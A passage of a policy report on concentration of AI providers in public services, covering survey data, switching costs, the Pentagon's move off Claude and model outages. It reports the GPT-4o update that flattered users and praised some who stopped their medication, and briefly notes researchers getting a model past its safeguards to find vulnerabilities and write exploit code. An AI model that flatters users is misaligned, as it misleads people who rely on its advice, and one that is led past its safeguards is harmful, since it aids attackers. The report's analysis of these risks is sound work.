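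Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported, up from 17% in 2022 and 33% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). They provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning those that matter most to the business. Because these made up only about 7% of all systems, the overall average understates how much firms rely on outsiders for important work. The averages also reflect a few large users, since ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported.

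DIGIT adds that the three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported at that layer. That implies an index of at least 2,080, even if the three are equal in size. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of those reported, while the top three model providers accounted for 44%. Depending on how the model providers' shares divide, 44% implies an index between about 650 and 1,940, well below the 2,770 from Tully and colleagues.

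These numbers conflict less than they appear to. The 2024 survey covered every kind of AI, including fraud detectors and credit-scoring models that specialist companies have sold for years. Only 17% of the uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models discussed here. The survey also counted relationships, so a small experiment could count as much as a system serving millions of customers.

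A survey can also miss dependence because firms describe the same arrangement differently. The Financial Stability Board found that when firms take a model from an outside provider and modify it, some report it as third-party and others as internally developed. The share of systems that rely on an outside provider's model is therefore probably higher than 39%. Firms may also know little about these models. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for their own, and that 81% relied on assurances from suppliers and on contracts.

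The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that advances in AI are deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". It also mentions recent incidents that showed how hard AI agents are to align and control, but this doesn't mean that shared providers caused those incidents or that the incidents spread through them.

### What is known about public bodies

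A survey of financial regulators provides rare data on which models public bodies use. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models and 24% used no foundation model. So about 63% of the regulators that used any foundation model used OpenAI's. In the financial industry, the figures were 76% for OpenAI, 57% for Google, 35% for Anthropic and 15% for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

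The industry figures add up to 183% because many firms multi-home, meaning they use several providers at once. Multi-homing is common elsewhere too. Kharazian found that 56.8% of US businesses on Ramp paid an AI provider in October 2026, with 44.8% paying Anthropic and 40.6% paying OpenAI. At least 28.6% of the businesses must therefore have paid both, which is half of those that paid any provider.

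Concentration is harder to interpret when firms use more than one provider (multi-homing). If 76% of firms use OpenAI somewhere, two randomly chosen firms have about a 58% chance of both being exposed to a fault in its models. That is far higher than the chance that two randomly chosen units of use share a provider. But each firm may depend on OpenAI for only part of its work. And a firm that pays two providers may still use one for customer letters and the other for writing code, so neither task has a backup model.

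The evidence for the UK public sector is strongest for cloud services. Stan (2026), in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk*, reported that nearly every UK public body depends on the big US cloud companies. *Rewiring the state* (2026), by the MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, says that the public sector depends on a small number of large suppliers for technology in general, naming Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and that the government is "worryingly comfortable" with this. That dependence is a reasonable concern, but we can infer little from it about how many services would share a flaw in a model.

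Information about models mostly comes from individual disclosures, like those about GOV.UK Chat and Consult. Computer Weekly reported in November 2026 that 10 of 11 AI tools at the Cabinet Office run on models from US firms, according to a freedom-of-information answer. This matters for the risk that a foreign government cuts off access, but the firms' nationality doesn't show how concentrated the supply is. If one US company supplied all ten, the index would be about 8,350. If three shared them as evenly as possible, it would be about 2,900.

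In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, made agreements under its OneGov programme that offered them AI assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a dollar or less per agency. Agencies can choose among these providers, but most could still choose the same one. At those prices, federal spending data would show almost nothing about which one they chose.

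### The data that are missing

The Financial Stability Board has set out what financial authorities could collect, and most of it would apply equally well to public services:

- **Criticality:** a register of critical AI services and their suppliers, and the number of major institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI.
- **Concentration:** the number of critical AI services that depend on a single provider, or on closely connected ones.
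- **Substitutability:** the relative cost and performance of widely used AI services.
- **Shared models:** the number of institutions using each of the widely used pre-trained models.

The count of shared models is closest to what is needed for premise 1, although the Financial Stability Board proposes it to detect whether similar models are making markets move together. The count would have to record the model version as well as the provider, because a provider may offer several models with different faults.

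Substitutability is the easiest of these to study from outside. The Financial Stability Board suggests using providers' published prices and public rankings of language models to assess it. But a high score on a general ranking doesn't show that a model can answer questions about a carer's payment, and two models with equal scores may make the same mistakes.

Assessing criticality requires the most local knowledge, because somebody has to find out what happens to citizens when a system goes wrong and whether staff could do the work without it. The Financial Stability Board doubts that surveys alone can establish this. For example, a public body might rate a note-taking assistant as minor and only later find that caseworkers rely on its notes when they decide claims.

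The data would also need frequent updating. Google's share fell from 21% to 9% in about a year, according to Menlo Ventures. Public bodies probably change providers more slowly, but a supplier can change the model behind an application without the public body doing anything. Fewer than half of the financial authorities surveyed by the Financial Stability Board collect AI monitoring data every year, and none collect it more often.

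Governments may struggle to produce even the simplest of these figures. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that inadequate data on digital spending already prevents the UK government from making informed decisions. A register of models would be harder to compile, because every software supplier would have to disclose which model it uses and report any changes.

### When every hospital uses the same provider

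Even a complete national count could miss concentration within a single service. Suppose a country has 30 hospitals, 30 councils and 30 benefits offices, and three providers serve 30 of these bodies each. The national index is 3,333 whether each provider serves ten bodies of each type or one provider serves all the hospitals, another all the councils and the third all the benefits offices.

Suppose 30 hospitals use AI providers that each fail in 1% of months, and any 20 hospitals can, with effort, take over the urgent work of the other ten. If every hospital uses the same provider, all 30 are in trouble in 1% of months and no unaffected hospital can help patients. If the hospitals are divided equally among three providers, some hospitals are in trouble in about 3% of months, but the other 20 can take over their urgent work unless two providers fail in the same month. If failures are independent,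 that would happen about once in 280 years.

The difference is probably larger for alignment failures, because hospitals ask similar questions. If a model tends to understate the urgency of certain symptoms, this could affect patients in every hospital that uses it for triage but never appear in a benefits office. Two hospitals with the same model are therefore more likely to fail together than a hospital and a benefits office that share one, but the national index treats both pairs alike.

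The problem is more extreme with ten sectors instead of three. If the sectors are of equal size and each relies entirely on its own provider, the national index is 1,000, well below the US threshold, while the index within every sector is 10,000. Under the test proposed earlier, premise 1 would appear false, because use across all public services would be spread over many providers, none with a large share. Yet if the hospitals' provider failed, no hospital would have an unaffected neighbour.

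One advantage of dividing providers by sector is that a single fault is less likely to disrupt every service a person needs. An elderly man leaving hospital may need a discharge letter, a care visit from the council and a change to his benefits, and one fault is less likely to disrupt all three if the three bodies use different providers. The same applies to a benefits office and the tribunal that reviews its decisions. The index should therefore be calculated within each group of services that cover for one another, check one another or serve the same people at the same time. A single hospital could belong to several such groups.

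Real hospitals would be difficult to assess this way from public information. Tully and colleagues estimate that US health systems spent $600 million in 2025 on software that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes, with Nuance's DAX Copilot leading the market and Abridge and Ambience among its competitors. Sales figures would show how concentrated the applications are. To find out how many hospitals a fault in one model would affect, someone would also need to know which models each product uses, and for which parts of the note.

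## Switching costs and lock-in: what keeps a deployer where it is

Provider concentration would matter less if a hospital could stop using a faulty model within a day or two. The hospital's switching costs determine whether it can do that.

The economist Paul Klemperer worked out much of the theory. His *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) distinguishes transaction costs, such as the work of closing one account and opening another, from learning costs, which arise when skill with one product is of little use with the next, and artificial costs, which sellers create, for example by offering a discount that customers lose if they leave. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a later survey by Joseph Farrell and Klemperer, explains that sellers may offer new customers a bargain, then charge them more once it is hard to leave. The OneGov agreements, which offered US agencies AI assistants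 for a dollar or less, would fit the first half of that pattern, though companies can have other reasons for charging so little.

### When moving pays

A deployer that weighs only its own costs will move if the gain over its planning horizon exceeds the switching cost. If moving saves g a year for T years and costs S, it moves only if gT > S. (A fuller version would give later savings slightly less weight.)

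Suppose the council's benefits assistant costs £200,000 a year, including the time staff spend correcting its answers. Another provider's model would do the same work for £140,000 a year, but moving to it would cost £150,000. If the council plans two years ahead, it stays, because the £120,000 it would save in running costs is less than the cost of moving. If it plans four years ahead, it would save £240,000, so it moves. The savings would cover the cost of moving after two and a half years.

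With the two-year horizon, the council is locked in, because it would choose the other provider if moving were free. Staying still makes sense, since moving would cost £150,000 and gain the council only £120,000. Its current provider could raise the price by almost £15,000 a year before leaving became worthwhile.

A neighbouring council might use the same provider because its model handles local benefit rules better. That council would stay even if switching cost nothing, so it is not locked in, although the two councils look identical from the outside.

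The saving may also end before the contract does. If the council's current provider is likely to release an equally good model in nine months, switching now would probably save the council only £45,000, even if it plans further ahead than that. Fast progress can therefore discourage switching, because customers who wait may get the improvement without moving.

The same reasoning applies to an alignment failure. Suppose staff discover that the assistant is sycophantic and that its wrong answers cost the council and its residents £30,000 a month. Switching would pay for itself in five months, but if the provider promises a repair in one month, the council may reasonably wait.

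### The technical costs

Sending questions to a different model may require only a few changes to the council's code. Most of the technical work is in adapting what the council has built around the old model.

A prompt is the written instructions that accompany each question. Developers usually adjust it by trial and error until a particular model behaves well, and another model may respond differently to the same words. The GDS design uses a language model at three steps, so a new model might need a new prompt for each.

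The council can keep its test questions, but it has to run them again and judge the new answers. Questions that staff wrote after catching the old model in particular mistakes are good at finding those mistakes but may miss new ones. A council with thorough tests can still switch more easily than one without, because it can find out quickly whether a new model is good enough.

Some deployers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. If the provider keeps the resulting weights, a deployer that switches can't take them along. It can reuse the examples to train another model, but it must pay for that training and check the new model from scratch.

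The search index can also tie a service to a provider. It stores the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so if the council changes embedding models, it must convert every passage again and check that searches still find the right pages. It can avoid this by changing only the language model, as long as the old provider still offers the embedding model separately.

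An assistant may also store notes from earlier conversations, such as that someone cares for her father and works on Tuesdays. If the provider stores these notes, the council needs a way to export them and must check that the new model uses them properly. The council has less to move if it keeps the notes in its own database.

Agents are likely to be the hardest part to replace. An agent might look up a claimant's record, work out what is missing and send a letter. The tools for these steps each need a connection to the model, and the agent's behaviour depends on when the model uses each one. An agent that misinterprets a new prompt might send a thousand bad letters, where a chatbot would give a bad answer, so the council needs to test sequences of actions as well as single answers.

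A council that buys a finished application avoids much of this work, because the software company can replace the model for all its customers. The council's switching cost is then the cost of leaving the application, which may be high even if the company changes models easily.

### The institutional costs

Staff learn how a particular model tends to fail and which answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about staff trusting the machine too much early in a change (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Staff may keep checking for the old model's mistakes and, for a while, miss the different ones the new model makes.

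Security certification can take longer than the engineering. A public body has to establish that a system is safe to use with sensitive records, and a new model may reopen questions the body had already settled. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months."

Notice periods and minimum payments in contracts make it harder to switch providers, and public bodies must also follow rules on how to choose a supplier. A council may have to invite bids before it can buy from someone else. An agreement that already covers several providers avoids some of this delay.

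Extra money helps less with these costs than with the technical ones. The council could hire more engineers to rewrite its prompts, but if a security review takes six months, the faulty model could stay in use throughout. After a serious alignment failure, the delay may matter more to citizens than the cost of the move.

### What the market data show

The best data on how businesses choose models come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They studied Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface. They measured use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

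The leading models on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. The ten most popular in December accounted for about 60% of use that month, up from about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point during the year.

This turnover doesn't rule out lock-in, because a provider can lose its lead without losing any customers. If a provider has half of a market that then doubles, and all the new use goes to a rival, its share falls to 25% even though nobody has left. Use of OpenRouter was growing fast, so this could explain some of the turnover.

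Demirer and colleagues also found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' major models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to attract new use instead of displacing existing models. Demand for a new model rarely comes from users of other companies' models, according to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*. An organisation may therefore change models several times and still depend on one provider.

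In the Azure data, more than half of firms used only one model in any month up to mid-2025, although the share using several had risen from about 25% to 50% in two years. Most firms that used several models put over 90% of their use on one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation, with little steady reliance on a second model.

That finding counts models on Azure, which may not match the number of providers a firm used. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so a firm with two models there might still have had one provider. A firm that used OpenAI's model on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would have counted as using one model. The abstract of the later version, which Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, mentions neither Azure nor the one-model finding. Kharazian's payment data, described earlier,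 suggest that about half of US businesses that pay for AI pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both findings could be right if firms pay for several models but rarely use two for the same job.

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores on standard tests. Yet on OpenRouter, a marketplace that makes switching easy, open models' share of use was about 25% in January 2025, rose to 45% in August and returned to 25% by December. A business spending $10,000 a month on a closed model there could apparently save $9,000 a month by switching to an open one. If it doesn't switch, it probably doesn't think the two models are equally good. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the test scores may miss important differences, or that users may worry about privacy, reputation or support.

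Some users may be slow to switch even between hosts of the same model. Several hosts often offer the same open model at very different prices, yet Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 1% gains only about 1.1% more use. Hosts also differ in speed and in how they handle data, so users may have good reasons not to choose the cheapest. But the response would probably be larger if all users were watching prices closely.

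### Why a marketplace understates public-sector costs

Demirer and colleagues note that marketplaces like OpenRouter lower switching costs. A developer who uses one doesn't need a new connection and account for every provider. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young companies that build apps, and programming accounted for nearly half of its recent use. We can infer little from their behaviour about a benefits office that needs a security review before it changes anything.

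A common interface removes only some of the costs:

| Cost of moving | Type | Does a common interface remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting software to the model | Technical | Mostly |
| Rewriting prompts | Technical | No |
| Running and judging tests | Technical | No |
| Repeating fine-tuning | Technical | No |
| Rebuilding the search index | Technical | No, if the embedding model changes |
| Moving stored memory | Technical | No, if the old provider holds it |
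| Rebuilding agents and their tools | Technical | Partly |
| Retraining staff | Institutional | No |
| Repeating security certification | Institutional | No |
| Changing contracts | Institutional | Partly, if one contract covers several providers |

Switching costs in the public sector may also vary greatly between services. A museum that uses a model to draft leaflets might be able to switch in an afternoon, while a hospital with several agents connected to patient records could face every cost in the table.

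### The Pentagon's move away from Claude

In 2026, the US Department of Defense had to make a large and unusually public move away from Anthropic's Claude, which its classified networks had relied on. Until early that year, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to operate on those networks, according to Scientific American.

This arrangement ended in a dispute over terms of use. The department wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on contractual limits on mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In late February, President Trump directed government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services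 to another provider (Bloomberg, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* dates the designation itself to 3 March.

Early reports differed on how hard the move would be. A source close to Palantir, the software company that helped host Claude on the classified networks, told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple. But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

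Reuters also reported that staff who had used Claude to search large data sets were in some cases doing the work by hand in tools such as Excel, and that developers expected to lose agents they had built. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps with weapons targeting, used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. One source said that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software.

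Some staff delayed the change. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. The switching rule helps explain this, because an agency that thinks it has an even chance of soon being allowed to stay must also expect an even chance of spending the switching cost for nothing. But many of the people Reuters interviewed also thought Claude was better than the alternatives, so their reluctance was partly preference rather than lock-in.

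By September, the move was much further along than Saunders's estimate had suggested. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% had moved and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (reported by Vincent). He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon had also added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its portal for general staff, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

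On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down the wider measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, in a separate case under a different law, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

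In October, Pentagon officials confirmed to the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's sources said Claude had remained in use until early that month, including for operations against Iran (reported in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk by 吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact and that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has an interest in presenting the switch as easy, since he also said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth.

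The whole process took about seven months, less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders gave for certification alone. This may be because the order came from the top and the department could speed up its own approvals. Claude's limited role may also have helped. Kahn described it in March as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent acting freely. A public body with more complex agents, or one that depends on another organisation's approval, might take longer.

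Even seven months would be a long time to keep using a model with a serious alignment failure. The Pentagon knew from the start that it had to leave, so its seven months don't include time to discover a fault. It also kept access to Claude while it prepared the replacements, which a deployer can't count on if access ends suddenly, as it did for two Claude models in June 2026.

### The risk that each agency leaves out

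An agency deciding whether to switch providers has much more reason to consider its own switching costs than the effects of its choice on other agencies. Economists call these effects externalities.

Suppose all 20 agencies from the earlier example use the same provider, which fails in 1% of months. When one agency fails alone, the harm to it and its users is £10,000. As before, the harm per agency is greater when agencies fail together, reaching £200,000 each if all 20 fail. One agency is considering a move to an independent, equally reliable provider, at a switching cost of £150,000.

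Over four years, each provider would fail about 0.48 times on average. Moving would reduce the agency's harm per failure from £200,000 to £10,000, an expected saving of about £91,000. That is less than its switching cost, so it stays. But its departure would also reduce the harm to each of the other 19 agencies from £200,000 to £190,000 per failure, together saving them another £91,000. The total benefit of about £182,000 exceeds the cost of moving.

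By the same calculation, the first four departures would be worth their cost if each agency moved to a different independent provider, but none of the four would choose to move on its own. A ministry that paid for all 20 services could count the full benefit and might decide to fund the moves.

The externality would remain even if switching cost nothing. Suppose the twentieth agency is now choosing its first provider, and would gain £120,000 more over four years from the model the other 19 use than from an independent one. It joins them because £120,000 exceeds the £91,000 of extra risk to itself, and it has no reason to count the other £91,000 of risk, which falls on others.

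These calculations again assume squared harm, and they leave out the faster discovery of shared faults. Where bunching adds no harm, as with the museums' opening hours, this externality disappears.

### How much of the concentration is lock-in?

According to Premise 2, switching costs keep public services with a few providers. The Pentagon's experience suggests that these costs can delay a large organisation's departure by months. It is much less clear whether they explain why so many organisations use the same providers to begin with.

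The best evidence for a different explanation comes from OpenRouter, where switching is easy but use is still concentrated. Demirer and colleagues found a Herfindahl-Hirschman index between 3,000 and 5,000 for many kinds of work, including programming and health, and close to 8,000 for translation. These figures measure tokens within one kind of work, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2,770 to 4,067 found earlier for business spending. But they show that customers can concentrate on a few providers even when little prevents them from leaving. Customers on a marketplace still have some tuned prompts and habits, so lock-in may also contribute.

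The Pentagon also relied on Claude for lack of approved alternatives. For a time, Claude was the only model publicly known to have met the Pentagon's security requirements for classified work. A department with one approved model will use it even if it has no attachment to that model and could switch for free. Approving more models would help in that situation, but lowering switching costs would not.

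To separate these causes, a government could ask each agency which approved model it would choose if it were starting today. Suppose 20 agencies are split 12, 4 and 4 among three providers, which gives an index of 4,400. If three of the 12 would choose differently today, making the split 9, 6 and 5, the index would fall to 3,550. Lock-in would account for 850 points, and the rest would come from what agencies prefer and which models they are allowed to use.

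Without such a survey, the most plausible reading is that lock-in explains less of the concentration than shared preferences do. GOV.UK Chat changed provider before its public launch, and the wider market has changed leaders while staying about as concentrated, as one would expect if many customers want whichever model seems best at the time. This could be different for hospitals or tax offices with deeply integrated agents, and it may change as more public bodies build them.

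Switching costs can also keep agencies spread across providers. If the 20 agencies are split 8, 6 and 6 among three providers and all come to prefer the same new model, high switching costs may preserve the split. If switching were free, they would all move to one provider, and the expected squared harm would rise from 1.4 to 4.0.

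## How one provider's fault reaches many services

Services that stay with one provider, whether by preference or lock-in, fail together only if a fault at the provider can reach all of them. How far the fault spreads depends on what the services share. Two councils that buy from the same company may run different models, or different versions of one model, so a fault that affects one council may never reach the other.

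### The routes

The host runs the model on many machines with identical copies of the weights, and sends each question from the council's benefits assistant to one of them. A hospital that uses the same version gets its answers from the same weights. If training has left the model with a tendency to tell people what they hope to hear, both services have that tendency from their first day. It appears only in response to certain questions, so the council might see it every week even if the hospital never does.

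An update can introduce a fault into services that had been working well. The council's software specifies a model by name, and the provider decides which weights that name refers to. Some names always refer to the same version, but the provider points others to a newer version when it releases one, so a service can change overnight without anyone at the council changing it.

Providers also surround their models with other software. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, block requests and answers that look dangerous. Default instructions set the model's tone, and other settings control how long it works on a problem. A change to any of these can affect many users even if the model's weights stay the same. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time one of its models spent thinking in ChatGPT, and accidentally reduced a setting meant for longer reasoning as well. According to OpenAI's *Model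 Release Notes*, the company restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days after the change. Such a mistake could affect council staff who use ChatGPT directly. A service that sends requests to the model through a programming interface (API) usually supplies its own instructions and has more control over the settings.

A power or network failure at a data centre can stop every model that runs there, including models from competing providers. A legal order or a commercial decision can stop one model on every host at once. If a provider cuts off a software supplier, all the public bodies that bought the supplier's product may lose it at the same time.

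The usual precautions each block only some of these routes:

| Route | Does a fixed version help? | Does a second host help? | Does another model from the same provider help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw already in the weights | No | No | Only if it lacks the flaw |
| Faulty update | Yes | Only if it still runs the old version | Yes, unless it gets the same change |
| Faulty filter or default setting | Not reliably | Sometimes | Only if its filter or setting differs |
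| Hosting outage | No | Yes | Only if it runs elsewhere |
| Legal or commercial cut-off | No | Rarely | Only if the cut-off spares it |

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

The sycophantic benefits assistant imagined earlier closely resembles a real case. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It praised some users even when they said they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. This was an alignment failure, since OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage such behaviour.

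The fault arose in the last stage of training, in which OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

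OpenAI's tests before launch missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on prepared sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch checked mainly for harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the other results were good. Users' approval, which had probably helped to cause the sycophancy, also helped the model pass.

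A dedicated test might not have settled the matter either. Adler, who used to work on safety testing at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asks what the tests would have shown.

The update spread much faster than most public bodies could have reviewed it. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the default instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

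The change to the instructions was quick because it used the same central control that had spread the fault, but it was only a partial repair. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that instructions can't simply switch off sycophancy once it has been trained into a model's weights (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

### Did the update reach services built on GPT-4o?

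Deployers that used GPT-4o through the programming interface could choose a version by name. According to OpenAI's list of models, "chatgpt-4o-latest" referred to whichever version ChatGPT was using, and The Decoder reported during the rollout that this was still so. The name "gpt-4o" referred to a version from August 2024, according to an early 2025 reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*.

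Services that used the plain name or a dated version therefore almost certainly never ran the flattering model, and services that used the moving name very probably did. This is an inference from how the names worked, because OpenAI's account of the failure covers only ChatGPT.

A national register that recorded model names but not versions could have listed two councils as using GPT-4o when only one used the version with the fault. It would therefore have overstated how many services could fail together.

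A month before the update, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned that the moving name was risky to build on because the model behind it tended to change without notice. OpenAI still offers such a name. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* tells developers that the company will regularly update the model behind the name, and recommends its GPT-6 models for production use. OpenAI updated the model again in October 2026.

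### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend access by all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

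The order didn't require a cut-off for Americans. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A public body would have had the same difficulty. A US city that ran a public assistant on Fable 5 could hardly have checked every resident's nationality before answering routine questions. After the cut-off, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they needed controls on the nationality of their AI users.

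The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. The disputed weakness had nothing to do with benefits advice or clinical notes, but the legal order cut off access for every kind of use, including these.

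Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, including more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the models disappeared, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait until Anthropic reconnected those services. Using the model through all three clouds would have protected a public service against an outage at one of them, but not against an order that applied to the model everywhere.

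Neither Anthropic nor Bove describes how customers coped. The simplest option was to switch to an older Claude model, which would have needed new tests but no new supplier. That would not have helped the Pentagon, whose dispute with Anthropic covered the whole company. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so probably very few public bodies had built a service around it. The same order would have done much more damage if it had applied to a model that caseworkers had relied on for a year.

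McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal. The restored model came with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When the classifier blocks a Fable 5 user's request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A government team using the model to maintain its software could therefore have seen different behaviour on 1 July without changing anything itself.

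### Looking for a case across public bodies

OpenAI's account concerns users of a consumer product, and Anthropic's customers lost access to a model that was working, so neither event shows one model's alignment failure harming several public bodies.

To show convincingly that a fault in one provider's model had affected more than one public body, someone would have to notice a pattern of wrong answers at one body, trace it to the model rather than to local instructions or outdated guidance, and find the same pattern at another body that runs the same version. The last step would be hard where public bodies don't know which model their software uses.

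If no such case came to light, that would be weak evidence that none had happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a shared alignment failure has already harmed several public bodies. If such a failure had only a 10% chance of being recognised and published, the absence of any report should lower that estimate only to 47%. If that chance were 80%, the estimate should fall to 17%. A loss of access is close to the 80% case, and sycophancy in benefits advice is probably closer to the 10% case.

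A lack of reports would be stronger evidence against large, obvious failures than against small or subtle ones. If a model had told every claimant in 20 councils to stop reporting their income, someone would very likely have noticed.

### Why a shared model need not fail everywhere

Services that run the same flawed model may still fail differently, because each has its own instructions, data, tools and staff. One council's assistant may only quote official guidance, which leaves little room for flattery. Another council may let the model write freely but have a caseworker check each answer, while a museum may use it only to translate leaflets.

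Suppose the 20 agencies all use one model, which develops a fault in 1% of months, and each agency's own safeguards have a 70% chance of stopping the fault. If the safeguards work independently, the correlation between any two agencies' failures is about 0.3, the chance that a fault gets past an agency's safeguards. The safeguards reduce the expected squared harm from 4.0 to 0.4, compared with 1.4 if the agencies were divided among three independent providers without such safeguards.

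The benefit depends on agencies using different safeguards. If all 20 agencies copied the same design, a fault that got past one agency's checks would get past everyone's. The average number of agencies failing would be the same as with independent safeguards, but the squared harm would be three times as high, at 1.2. A government that gives every council the same well-tested template gets good checks but loses some of the variety that would limit how far a fault spreads.

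Researchers have tested how much shared components lead to shared failures, mostly in older, simpler systems. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured how often every system failed the same person and compared that with the rate expected by chance.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on US census records for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. Some sets of models learned from the same people's records, and others from the records of different people in the same population. Sharing records generally led to more joint failures, with some exceptions. The models' error rates were almost identical in both arrangements, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

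Sharing a model gave less consistent results. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs, some using CLIP, a large general-purpose image model, and others trained from scratch. The systems trained from scratch failed together more than the CLIP-based ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggested that CLIP's much broader training had kept the systems based on it from picking up quirks of the photo collection. If so, a shared model with broad training can sometimes reduce joint failures.

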